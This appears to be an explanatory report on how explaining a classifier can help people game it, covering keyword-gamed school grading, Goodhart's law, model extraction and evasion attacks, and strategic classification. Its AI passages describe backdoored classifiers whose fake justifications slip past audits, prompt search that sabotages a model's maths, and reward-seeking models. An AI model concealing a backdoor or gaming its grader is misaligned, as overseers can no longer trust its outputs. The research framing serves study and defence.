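# How explaining a classifier can help to defeat it

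## What counts as a classifier, and what counts as explaining it

A classifier is a procedure that takes an input and returns a label or a score. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam"; a credit model takes a loan application and returns a number. Banks, schools, police forces and websites use classifiers to sort people and documents, and AI companies use them to train their systems and to block dangerous requests. People who face a classifier's decisions often ask how it works. Telling them lets them contest mistakes and lets outsiders judge whether the classifier is any good. The usual objection is that people who learn what a classifier checks for can supply it or hide it without changing anything else.

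### Scores, targets and the gap between them

Most classifiers use a function f to give each input x a score f(x), then use a threshold t to turn the score into a label. They flag x if f(x) ≥ t and otherwise let it through. In Google's tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a filter scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both count as spam with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does with a threshold of 0.95. In this report, "verdict" means the output alone, whether it is a label or a score.

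A classifier's verdict is a guess about a target property, which is whatever the classifier's owner wants to detect or reward, such as being spam, being able to repay a loan or knowing some history. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) argue in the law review article *The Algorithm Game* that owners can never measure this property directly, so they rely on proxies, measurable features that have accompanied the property in the past. Even the best breath test for drunk drivers measures alcohol and only approximates impairment.

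The gap is the set of inputs on which the verdict and the target property disagree. Some of these inputs score high without having the property (false positives), and others have the property but score low (false negatives). A spammer wants a low score, so everything below applies to spammers with the sign reversed.

Gaming means raising a score without improving the target property. Bambauer and Zarsky's example is a wellness programme that estimates health from food purchases and a fitness tracker. Someone who starts to exercise and eat well is not gaming the programme, because their health improves along with the estimate. Someone who buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the tracker to the dog is gaming it. Bambauer and Zarsky also require the change to be deliberate. It is better to drop that condition, because a computer program can drift towards higher scores during training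 without anyone planning it.

The spam filter is a detector, a classifier that reports whether something is present. A grader scores work. Edgenuity, an online teaching platform, had an automatic grader. More than 20,000 US schools were using the platform six months into the pandemic, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

Reward models and safety filters are classifiers used with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers improve it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded answers more likely. A reward model supplies that reward. A company might show people pairs of chatbot answers, ask which they prefer,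 and train a reward model to predict their preferences for answers nobody has read. A safety filter blocks harmful requests or outputs, such as a question about how to build a bomb. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and classifiers can score it too.

The Edgenuity grader shows how little it can take to find a gap in a classifier. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that a 12-year-old in Los Angeles got 50 per cent on his first history assignment, less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, concluded that a program was marking him and began to experiment. Two full sentences followed by a string of relevant keywords earned full marks every time. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*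 quotes her as writing that her son went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Teachers could review the marks, but pupils said that teachers did not seem to.

### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is any information, true or false, about how the classifier decides, beyond the verdict itself. The four main kinds differ in who writes them, who reads them and what keeps them accurate.

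A published rule comes from the classifier's owner, and anyone can read it, including people who have not yet applied for anything. Edgenuity published one on its website, under which an answer with none of the expected keywords earns zero and an answer with at least one earns 100 per cent. Readers will rely on such a rule and can test it, so the owner has some reason to keep it true, but it may be incomplete. Edgenuity's rule does not explain the boy's score of 50. His assignment may have had more than one question, or the rule may have left something out. Banks and credit bureaus commonly name the features they use but keep the exact weights secret, according to *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019).

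A decision-maker can give the person affected a reason for one decision, such as "We refused your application because your debts are high for your income." Regulators increasingly demand such justifications. The reason should be true of that case, but it may leave out how much lower the debts would have to be, or whether the same reason would lead to anyone else's refusal.

A second program can also compute an explanation by analysing the classifier. The explanation may list the features that mattered most to a verdict or give a counterfactual, a change that would have flipped the verdict ("with £2,000 less debt you would have got the loan"). Engineers, auditors and sometimes applicants read these explanations. A counterfactual is easy to check, because the applicant can make the change and apply again. A list of important features simplifies a complicated function and can lead people to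 make the wrong changes. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper on explanations for people who will act on them, warns that explanations can lead people to take steps that harm them, and shows that counterfactual explanations avoid this by design.

Lastly, a language model used as a classifier can describe in words what it checked. Anyone who can query the model can read this account, but nothing guarantees that it is true, since it is just more text from the model. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested an extreme case. The experimenters gave models that sort news stories a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen label, and also trained them to justify the label with plausible evidence from the story. Such a model can quote the story word for word even when the trigger determined its label. An audit that looked for explanations without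 support in the text caught some of the attacks, but even at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean stories, 46 to 63 per cent of the attacks still succeeded.

### The argument in four premises

The case against disclosure, stated carefully, has four premises:

1. The classifier has a gap.
2. The explanation makes the gap easier to find.
3. The reader can act on it cheaply.
4. The reader gains from the score and not from the target property.

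If all four hold, disclosure raises scores without raising the target property.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives a similar list of prerequisites. The proxy must be loose enough to leave "wiggle room"; the disclosure must concern features that people can change; changing them must be worthwhile; and the change must improve the person's result on the proxy without making the person more deserving. The last condition concerns the effect of the change, whereas premise 4 concerns what the reader wants, and either can hold without the other.

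Premise 1 depends on which way the classifier errs. Where a classifier wrongly rejects people, an explanation can help them to correct the error. Cofone and Strandburg's 2019 article mentions job applicants who alter their names to get round a model that has learned the prejudices of past recruiters, which fools the classifier but improves its decisions.

Premise 2 is a comparison with what the reader already knew. People already assume that a parole board considers behaviour in prison, so confirming it adds little; a prisoner would need to learn how much it counts. A bare list of features may not help much either, because when dozens of features combine in complicated ways, a person who knows them all may still not know which changes would reverse the verdict.

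The two lawyers expect most gaming to fail because people can't change what the classifier looks at, or would have to give up too much to change it. A job applicant who is 5'1" can learn that the employer prefers tall candidates but can't become taller. A drug courier can learn that last-minute tickets bought with cash draw attention, but may have good business reasons for buying them that way. Premise 3 also implicitly requires gaming to be easier than the honest route, as well as worth the prize. A pupil has little reason to type keywords if doing so takes as long as learning the chapter.

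Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure leads to gaming in only a narrow range of cases, and they suspect that owners sometimes cite the risk of gaming to hide bad design. Their argument seems strong for people, but it is less clear that it carries over to a program in training. Changing twenty features at once is hard for a loan applicant but may be easy for a model that gets thousands of scored attempts.

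### Three thought experiments

If a classifier has no gap, every input that scores well has the property. The owner can publish the whole classifier, because people can only improve their scores honestly. Premise 1 fails for such a classifier, and so does the conclusion.

It is hard to know that there is no gap, because a classifier can be right about every case so far and wrong about the cases that people create once they know the rule. In a 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg imagine police who treat anyone seen entering a gang's hideout as a member. This works almost perfectly until the gang finds out and moves, or starts inviting outsiders to parties. The rule's past accuracy is a poor guide here because the gang could break the link between hideout and membership. Cofone and Strandburg think such cases are unusual, since a proxy is usually accurate for the same reason that it is hard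 to fake. For example, few people without a commitment to community service will volunteer ten hours a week for five years to get a charity job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it was already a poor sign of commitment before anyone knew the rule.

Even when the gap exists, the reader may want the target property. A pupil who wants to learn history has no use for the keyword trick. If she is told what the grader checks, she might look up the terms she had missed. The explanation harms her only if she mistakes the criteria for the subject and learns only the keywords.

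Premise 4 fails for her, but disclosure can do good even where the premise holds. Suppose a borrower cares only about getting the loan. She learns that lenders reward punctual payment and low debt, so she pays on time and borrows less. She becomes a safer borrower because that was the easiest way to raise her score. The classifier's owner partly controls whether improving is easier than gaming the classifier. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model a firm that sets its classifier first and individuals who then choose between real improvement and manipulation, each with its own cost and chance of working. They identify conditions under which the firm's choice of classifier both prevents manipulation and makes improvement the better option.

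The last experiment is an explanation that is false but believed. If pupils are wrongly told that the grader counts semicolons, they will use more of them. Their scores won't change, so the explanation doesn't help them defeat the grader, but it still changes their behaviour. Whether an explanation is true affects whether gaming works, but has little effect on whether people try it. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, amid a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, this made a check-in nearly useless as a sign of who was there. Users could join in without knowing whether the rumour was accurate. The same point applies to reward-seeking, in which an AI model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

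If a classifier returns its verdicts quickly, a false belief about it, such as that semicolons improve the verdict, should not last long, because people can see that the semicolons don't help. The belief could last for years if verdicts are slow, rare or secret.

### Answer keys, guesswork and Goodhart's law

Scores can part from the target property without any explanation, and it is easy to blame disclosure for what something else did.

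A leaked answer key gives the right responses to particular questions, whereas an explanation of how the grader works also applies to questions that nobody has written yet. The Edgenuity pupils had some of both. The keywords for a given question, which one pupil said were online "nine times out of ten", served as an answer key. The rule that keywords were enough was an explanation, and without it a list of keywords would only have helped pupils revise. Some pupils earned a perfect score without a key by pasting the question itself into the answer box.

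Blind trial and error uses only the classifier's verdicts. Simmons says she worked out the grader's rule this way from her son's marks, although the rule was on the company's website. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people keep trying to improve their outcomes when the owner withholds the classifier. (Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects adapt to them.) The harm from an explanation is therefore only the gaming it adds to what people would have managed by guesswork. For a grader as crude as Edgenuity's, that addition may have been small.

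Goodhart's law is the most general of the three. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in the 1990s, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this history.

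Much of what goes by that name involves no reader and no explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The regressional one is pure statistics. Let the measure M be the goal G plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_G² and σ². Among candidates who measure m, the average value of the goal is then

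m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ²).

If true quality and measurement error have equal variances, candidates who measure three points above average are typically only one and a half points better, because picking the top scorers also picks the lucky ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will miss better players who are a little shorter, even though no one has tried to deceive it.

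In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it. In the causal mechanism, the person in charge breaks the relationship by acting on it, for example by building so many windmills that they change the wind the model predicted. Gaming by a reader falls under the adversarial mechanism, the only one that needs another agent with its own aims.

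El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how common very large errors are. Pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form, and long tails make these failures more likely. An explanation can increase the damage by changing which inputs the classifier receives. Nature determines how common tall basketball players are, but pupils who know about the keywords can give the answers on which the grader is most wrong.

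## What an explanation tells that a verdict does not

Premise 2 holds only if an explanation saves people some trial and error. For a simple classifier, we can work out how much it saves with arithmetic.

### A lender with a hundred features

Suppose a lender's form asks for 100 numbers, but the lender's classifier uses only three of them: savings and debts, both in thousands of pounds, and years at the current address. The score is

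2 × savings + years at address − 2 × debts,

and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 6. The classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights are (2, 1, −2) for the three features and zero for the other 97. An applicant with £1,000 in savings, two years at her address and £2,000 of debt scores 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and the lender turns her down.

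If she sees only verdicts, she has 161,700 possible triples of features to choose between. A yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the possibilities, so she needs at least 18 verdicts (log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3), whichever applications she submits. If she started from an application near the borderline and pushed each feature to both extremes, one at a time, she might need 200. Testing features in batches would be quicker but could mislead her, because an extra £1,000 of savings and an extra £1,000 of debt cancel out.

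The lender could spare her all of this by telling her, "We look only at your savings, your debts and how long you have lived at your address." She still wouldn't know the weights, but she could then find them with few verdicts. By halving the range each time, she can use ten verdicts to find the value of one feature at which the answer flips, to within a thousandth of the range. Three well-chosen points where the answer flips determine the classifier, so she needs about 30 verdicts.

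A counterfactual would give her the weights as well. The nearest accepted application, by ordinary straight-line distance, differs from hers by

6 × (2, 1, −2) / (2² + 1² + 2²) = (4/3, 2/3, −4/3).

That is £1,333 more in savings, eight more months at her address and £1,333 less debt. The shortest path to the boundary between "yes" and "no" always runs in the direction of the weights, so she can read off their ratio, 2 : 1 : −2. The 97 features that stay the same must have zero weight. The new application lies exactly on the boundary, which gives her the threshold. She now has the whole classifier from one explanation, except its overall scale, which doesn't affect any verdict.

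She learns less if the lender measures distance differently. A lender that minimised the total amount of change might tell her only to save another £3,000, which reveals one weight at most. Even then she could get the rest by asking more often. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that when counterfactuals all point the same way, one reveals that direction and p more are enough to recover a linear classifier with p features exactly, for a total of 101 with this lender.

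The applicant can make honest use of what she has learned, by saving money and paying off her debts. Or she can give her parents' address, where she has been on the electoral roll for eight years, and score 2 + 8 − 4 = 6. The explanation helps her equally with both. It doesn't include the fact that addresses are easier to fake than savings, but she already knew that. To find the gap, she needs to know how the classifier decides and which inputs lack the target property. Most research on explanations measures only how quickly people can learn how the classifier decides.

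### Copying a model from its gradients

Researchers usually measure how much more an explanation reveals than a verdict by using model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of a classifier from its answers. A copy helps the attacker game the classifier because they can test any number of changes in private before submitting one.

The most informative explanation in this research is the gradient, which lists how fast the score would change with a slight increase in each feature. For image classifiers, it is often shown as a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so one gradient from the lender would reveal the whole classifier except its threshold.

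Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove a similar result for small neural networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0), with i running from 1 to h.

Each of the h hidden units takes a weighted sum of the d inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of these values. With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm of Milli and colleagues finds a function identical to f after at most a constant times h log(h/δ) queries, each of which returns the score and the gradient. This bound does not depend on the number of inputs, d. An attacker who sees only scores needs at least a constant times dh queries.

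A network with d inputs and h hidden units has dh + h unknown numbers. Each score gives an attacker one number, while each gradient gives d. If the network has 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the attacker can collect its 78,500 unknowns 784 at a time from gradients, instead of one at a time from scores. The proof relies on the gradient staying constant until the input crosses a line where some hidden unit switches on or off. The jump in the gradient at that line equals the unit's weights, up to a sign.

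The theorem makes three assumptions about the vectors Aᵢ: they have length one, no two are parallel, and they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. One can rewrite any such network to satisfy the first two, but linear independence rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

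Researchers trained copies to match both the outputs and the gradients of a target model. For a one-layer network that reads handwritten digits, one gradient query replaced 784 ordinary ones. For a convolutional network, a standard design for images, the copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. Gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold for two larger networks that sort colour photographs, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and hardly at all when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11. All these networks are tiny compared with current language models, so the hundredfold reductions are a poor guide to what gradients would reveal about those models.

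Explanations make a model easier to copy, but they are not always necessary. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer ReLU Networks From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that an attacker can recover any such network, up to a small error, from its outputs alone, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Even with gradients, copying a classifier can take millions of queries. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. One of these attacks, MEGEX (2021), is meant for attackers who have no suitable images and must generate their own. On a standard set of small photographs, a comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81 per cent accuracy. MEGEX needed 2.5 million to match that accuracy, and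 reached 92 per cent with 20 million. Few people could send a company even 2.5 million queries without anyone noticing.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A bank is unlikely to give its customers gradients, but it might well give them counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested how much these reveal about small neural networks trained on three public datasets. The networks predicted whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000, whether offenders in Florida would reoffend, and whether Taiwanese credit card users would default. The attackers sent realistic records, received a verdict and one counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on the results. The table gives the copy's fidelity, the share of new cases on which it agreed with the original. Ranges cover attackers with and without knowledge of the network's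 design.

| Task | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

On these figures, 250 queries with counterfactuals worked better than thousands without them. But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of counterfactuals, because the verdict-only copies look badly trained. The income copy predicted people's real incomes correctly 76 per cent of the time, about what it would have scored by predicting "under $50,000" for everybody. On reoffending, attackers without counterfactuals did better when they didn't know the network's design than when they did, which is hard to explain if the training worked properly. The attack also depends on knowing what realistic records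 look like. On the income task, attackers who had to send random records reached only 84 to 86 per cent fidelity after 1,000 queries.

Later attacks use counterfactuals more efficiently. A learning program that knows only that the lender rejected an application scoring 0 and accepted one scoring 6 might reasonably put the threshold halfway between them, at 3, which could be wrong. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *DualCF* (2022) avoids this kind of error by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which gives the attacker points on both sides of the boundary. Their survey also covers an attack that exactly recovers decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions.

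Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is dangerous in every setting. Importance scores for individual pixels were too uninformative to help one attack copy image classifiers, although the same kind of score helped it copy classifiers for tables of data. They also say that studies should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation, keeping the attacker's knowledge and number of queries the same. Many studies change several things at once. Even the number of queries can mislead, because some explanation programs run the classifier many times to produce a single explanation. Such an explanation summarizes verdicts that the attacker could have collected alone, so it saves the attacker the work of collecting them.

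### Changing an input until the verdict flips

Evasion is closer to gaming than copying is. The attacker alters an input slightly until the classifier mislabels it, without changing the thing itself. A doctored photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 with and without explanations. When the classifier returned its probabilities, attacks without an explanation succeeded on 7 per cent of images after 1,000 queries, while attacks with the gradient as the explanation succeeded on 77 per cent. When it returned only its top label, the figures were 2 and 61 per cent. Overall, explanations close to the gradient cut the number of queries needed for a given success rate about tenfold.

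Attackers want the gradient because it is the direction in which a small change has the most effect. Those who don't have it can estimate it by nudging the image in random directions and averaging the results, but the estimate is noisy. If the image consists of n numbers, g is the true gradient and the attacker averages B nudges, the total variance of the estimate is

(n + 1) ‖g‖² / B.

A colour picture 224 pixels square has n = 150,528, so making the noise small takes a huge number of nudges. An attacker with an explanation can nudge the picture partly in the direction it gives. Relying on the explanation alone would remove the variance but leave a squared error of ‖g‖²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the explanation and the gradient g. That error is zero if the two line up, and rises to ‖g‖² if they are at right angles, when the explanation is no use.

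Quan and colleagues attribute the tenfold saving to lower variance, but their formula doesn't quite support this. In the experiments they kept a weight of 0.9 on the random directions, which by the formula cuts the variance by only about a fifth. A simpler cause may matter more. With 150,000 dimensions, a random nudge is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient and barely moves the score, whereas a nudge along a good explanation moves it more.

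Explanations can also raise an attack's success rate. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), attackers who used explanations to choose which features to change lowered the accuracy of the target models by a further 13.4 per cent on average. On one dataset, the accuracy of four out of five models fell to zero. The paper attributes this to the dataset's yes-or-no features, each of which an attacker could reverse in one step. Premise 3 holds in all these experiments because the attackers, unlike a loan applicant, could change whatever they liked.

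### Explanations that are wrong or vague

There is good evidence that explanations are often unfaithful to the classifier, which is a natural reason to doubt that they teach an attacker much. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) points out that different methods of ranking features often disagree about the same prediction, and that people have extracted fair-looking explanations from models they knew to be unfair.

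The experiments by Quan and colleagues are a direct test of the second half. Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM are two methods whose saliency maps differ sharply from the gradient. Attackers who treated these maps as gradients did worse than attackers with no explanation at all, as the objection predicts. But when the attackers first trained a substitute model to reproduce both the classifier's labels and its maps, and then used the substitute to plan the attack, the same maps cut the number of queries by a factor of two to three. The maps didn't have to be accurate for this to work. They only had to depend on the classifier in a way that the attackers, who knew which method produced them, could imitate. (Noise that an owner adds on purpose would weaken that dependence.)

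Quan and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested copying. Some explanations cut the number of queries by 84 to 90 per cent on two standard image datasets. On a set of Covid images and a set of time series, most explanations made no clear difference, and a few made the copies worse. The Covid and time-series classifiers had fitted their training data so closely that most of their explanations were almost zero everywhere, which left attackers little to match.

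Language models that explain themselves have a different weakness. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could give counterfactuals, changes to the input that would reverse their own decisions, and found a trade-off. The changes that did reverse the verdict tended to be larger than necessary, while attempts at smaller ones tended to fail. If such a model had turned down the loan applicant, it might have told her that she would have succeeded with £50,000 in savings, which would be true but would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

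Still, she now knows of one application that the lender would accept and one that it rejected, and she could find the boundary between them with about ten more verdicts. If the counterfactual were false, she could find that out with a single verdict. Unfaithful explanations therefore protect a classifier mainly when verdicts are scarce, because an attacker who can get plenty of them can treat any explanation as a hint and check it.

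### Comments as well as scores

Much of the feedback that language models receive is in words. A program that grades code can return a score of zero alone or with the error message. A refusal with a reason also combines a verdict with a comment.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments let the learner tell different rewards apart. Intuitively, the learner could work out the reward from the comments and ignore the rest. Learning can be easier when the comments contain more than the reward. Comments can help even without revealing the reward, if they carry information about the best action.

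*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) provides experimental evidence. It presents a procedure, also called GEPA, that improves a language model's prompt (its written instructions) without changing the model. The procedure runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the scores along with any comments, such as error messages or lists of unmet criteria. A language model uses this feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better, then repeats the process.

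Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a common form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using scores alone. They tested a small model, Qwen3 8B, on six kinds of task, including answering questions from several documents and solving competition mathematics. The model's average score was 45.2 at the start. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9 with 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA raised it to 54.9 with about 3,900. On a test of following instructions, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts, 35 times fewer than reinforcement learning used. Reinforcement learning did better only on one set of competition problems, where it scored 38 per cent and GEPA scored 32.

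The comments don't explain all of GEPA's advantage over reinforcement learning. The two methods also differ in what they change, since GEPA revises instructions and reinforcement learning updates the model. In addition, GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next from all those that are the best so far on at least one example. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always revised the best prompt overall, the average gain on four of the tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The comments stayed the same, so the selection rule accounts for about half of the 12.4-point gain.

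The procedure works just as well for someone who wants a bad result. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini, fail at competition mathematics. The instructions still had to describe the task correctly and completely. GEPA found irrelevant additions that cut accuracy on a fresh set of problems from 76 to 10 per cent.

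This was sabotage rather than gaming, because the scores still reflected whether the answers were right. If GEPA had instead worked on Edgenuity's history questions, with comments such as "two expected keywords missing", it would presumably have written a prompt telling the model to include keywords.

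## Published rules and the people who adapt to them

A designer who publishes a rule can try to predict how people will respond and allow for that. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) puts this idea into mathematical form. It begins with school admissions. Pupils tend to do better if their parents own many books, so a school could use book ownership to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

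### A game in two moves

The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f that returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each applicant then decides whether to change their features from x to some other y, at a cost c(x, y). The applicant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. An applicant whom the rule would reject therefore looks for the cheapest change that would get them in, and makes it if it costs less than 2. Everyone else stays put. If Δ(x) stands for the features an applicant ends up with, and h(x) for the correct verdict, the designer's payoff is

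Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

which is the share of people the classifier gets right. The correct verdict depends on x, the features before any change, so the model treats all adaptation as gaming.

Suppose that applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that those with 60 or more are qualified. Applicants can buy coaching in exam tricks, which raises their scores without teaching them anything, but nobody will pay for more than ten extra points. If the school publishes a bar of 60, everyone with a true score above 50 gets in, including the 10 per cent of applicants who are between 50 and 60 and therefore unqualified. If it publishes a bar of 70, applicants between 60 and 70 buy coaching and get in, while those below 60 would need more than ten points, so the school makes almost no mistakes.

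Raising the bar works whenever costs are separable, which roughly means that every set of features has a price tag and a change costs the difference between two tags. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. In general,

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where c₂ prices the features an applicant wants and c₁ prices the ones they have. If two applications have the same price tag, anyone who can reach one can reach the other, so a rule that accepts only one of them keeps nobody out. The designer can ignore everything except the price and just choose where to put the bar.

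Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing it. The designer collects examples of people whose features and correct verdicts are known, ideally from before anyone had a reason to adapt. For each person, the algorithm finds the highest price tag they could reach by spending 2, and treats it as a possible bar. It then counts how many of the examples each bar would get wrong if everyone within reach crossed it, and picks the bar with the fewest errors. With m examples, the result is within ε of the best possible accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

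2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The formula requires about 1.75 million examples to be 95 per cent sure of coming within five percentage points. That figure covers the worst case, and a school choosing a single number would presumably need far fewer. Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They set the cost of each change, such as removing a link to malware, by guessing how much revenue a spammer would lose from it. The method beat a standard classifier even when the guesses were somewhat wrong and spammers gamed the system only a little.

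A drawback of the method is that it weights features by how difficult or expensive they are to change, whether or not they predict anything. Book ownership may predict success well, but the school has to give up most of that information because books are cheap. Hardt and colleagues accept that in some cases only a secret rule will perform well.

Some costs don't come from price tags. If a school selects by address, the cost of qualifying depends on how far a family has to move, so the same street can be cheap for one family to reach and expensive for another. Accepting one street also lets in everybody who lives close enough to move there. For costs like these, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Nearly optimal" here means within 1/n^η of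 the best accuracy, where n is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This standard gets stricter as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't exclude a fast method that always comes within, say, five percentage points. In a middle case, applicants have k ways to adapt, each with its own price list. An extended algorithm handles this, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

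### The price of opacity

A school that has raised its bar to allow for gaming might still want to keep the bar secret, as an extra precaution. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this can backfire. People who don't know the rule f will respond to their best guess at it, f̂. Let err(f, f̂) be the share of people the school gets wrong in that case, and err(f, f) the share it gets wrong when everyone knows the rule. The price of opacity is

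err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

If the price of opacity is positive, the school would do better to publish its bar. Suppose the bar is 70 but everyone thinks it is 60. Applicants who score between 60 and 70 see no need for coaching and don't get it, so the school wrongly rejects them all. Its error is 10 per cent, compared with almost nothing if it had published the bar, so the price of opacity is ten percentage points.

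A much better guess at the bar may not help applicants. If they think it is 69 when it is higher, those scoring between 60 and 69 get just enough coaching to reach 69, and the school still rejects them.

| Bar that applicants believe in | Qualified people the school rejects | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 to 70: they stay put | 10% |
| 69 | 60 to 70: nearly all pay for coaching and stop at 69 | 10% |
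| 70 (the true bar) | Nobody | 0% |
| 71 | 60 to 61: they give up | 1% |
| 75 | 60 to 65: they give up | 5% |

The guess of 69 differs from the true rule for only 1 per cent of applicants, but it changes the verdict for 10 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose verdict changes the enlargement set. This set can be much larger than the original disagreement because applicants gather just above what they believe is the bar, where a small error changes the most verdicts.

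Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone in the enlargement set would have got in under the published rule but is kept out by the secret one. This makes sense because anyone who can stumble into acceptance with reasonable effort could also have got there with full information. Secrecy therefore corrects the school's mistake if the person was unqualified and creates a new one if the person was qualified. The price of opacity is the share of applicants in this set who are qualified minus the share who are unqualified.

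The price of opacity depends heavily on whether the designer has already allowed for gaming. A published bar of 70 already keeps out everyone who is unqualified, so secrecy can only do harm. Suppose instead that the school naively sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, it admits everyone from 50 to 60 by mistake. If it keeps the bar secret and people think it is 50, nobody between 50 and 60 bothers with coaching, and the error falls from 10 per cent to zero. The price of opacity is then minus ten percentage points. The usual instinct to hide a rule therefore makes sense for a naive rule but not for one designed to be published.

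The school has trouble in the first case because it doesn't know what applicants believe. If it knew that they all believed the bar was 60, it could set the real one at 60.1 and make almost no mistakes. In practice, people form beliefs about secret rules from friends, news reports and websites. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. In their experiments with a large set of loan requests, secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

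One weakness of this argument is that it assumes applicants treat their best guess as certain. Somebody who thinks the bar is about 69 would probably aim a little higher to be safe, and that would remove much of the damage in the second row of the table.

### Publishing part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) drops the assumption that applicants know the exact rule. Instead, they have a list of rules they consider possible, with a probability for each, and the designer can shorten the list without naming the true rule. Shortening it can make the classifier more accurate, even though it also makes gaming easier.

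Suppose the school cannot change its bar of 65. If it publishes the bar, everyone above 55 gets in, including the unqualified 5 per cent between 55 and 60. If it keeps the bar secret, and applicants think that 15, 40, 65 and 90 are equally likely, then reaching 65 has only a one-in-four chance of making a difference. The expected benefit of coaching falls from 2 to 0.5, which is enough to justify gaining only 2.5 points. Applicants between 60 and 62.5 are qualified but don't get coached, so the school wrongly rejects them.

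Now suppose it announces that the bar is either 65 or 90. The chance that reaching 65 matters rises to a half, so applicants will pay for up to five points. Everyone above 60 gets in, nobody below 60 does, and the error disappears. (Some applicants between 85 and 90 also pay for coaching they don't need.)

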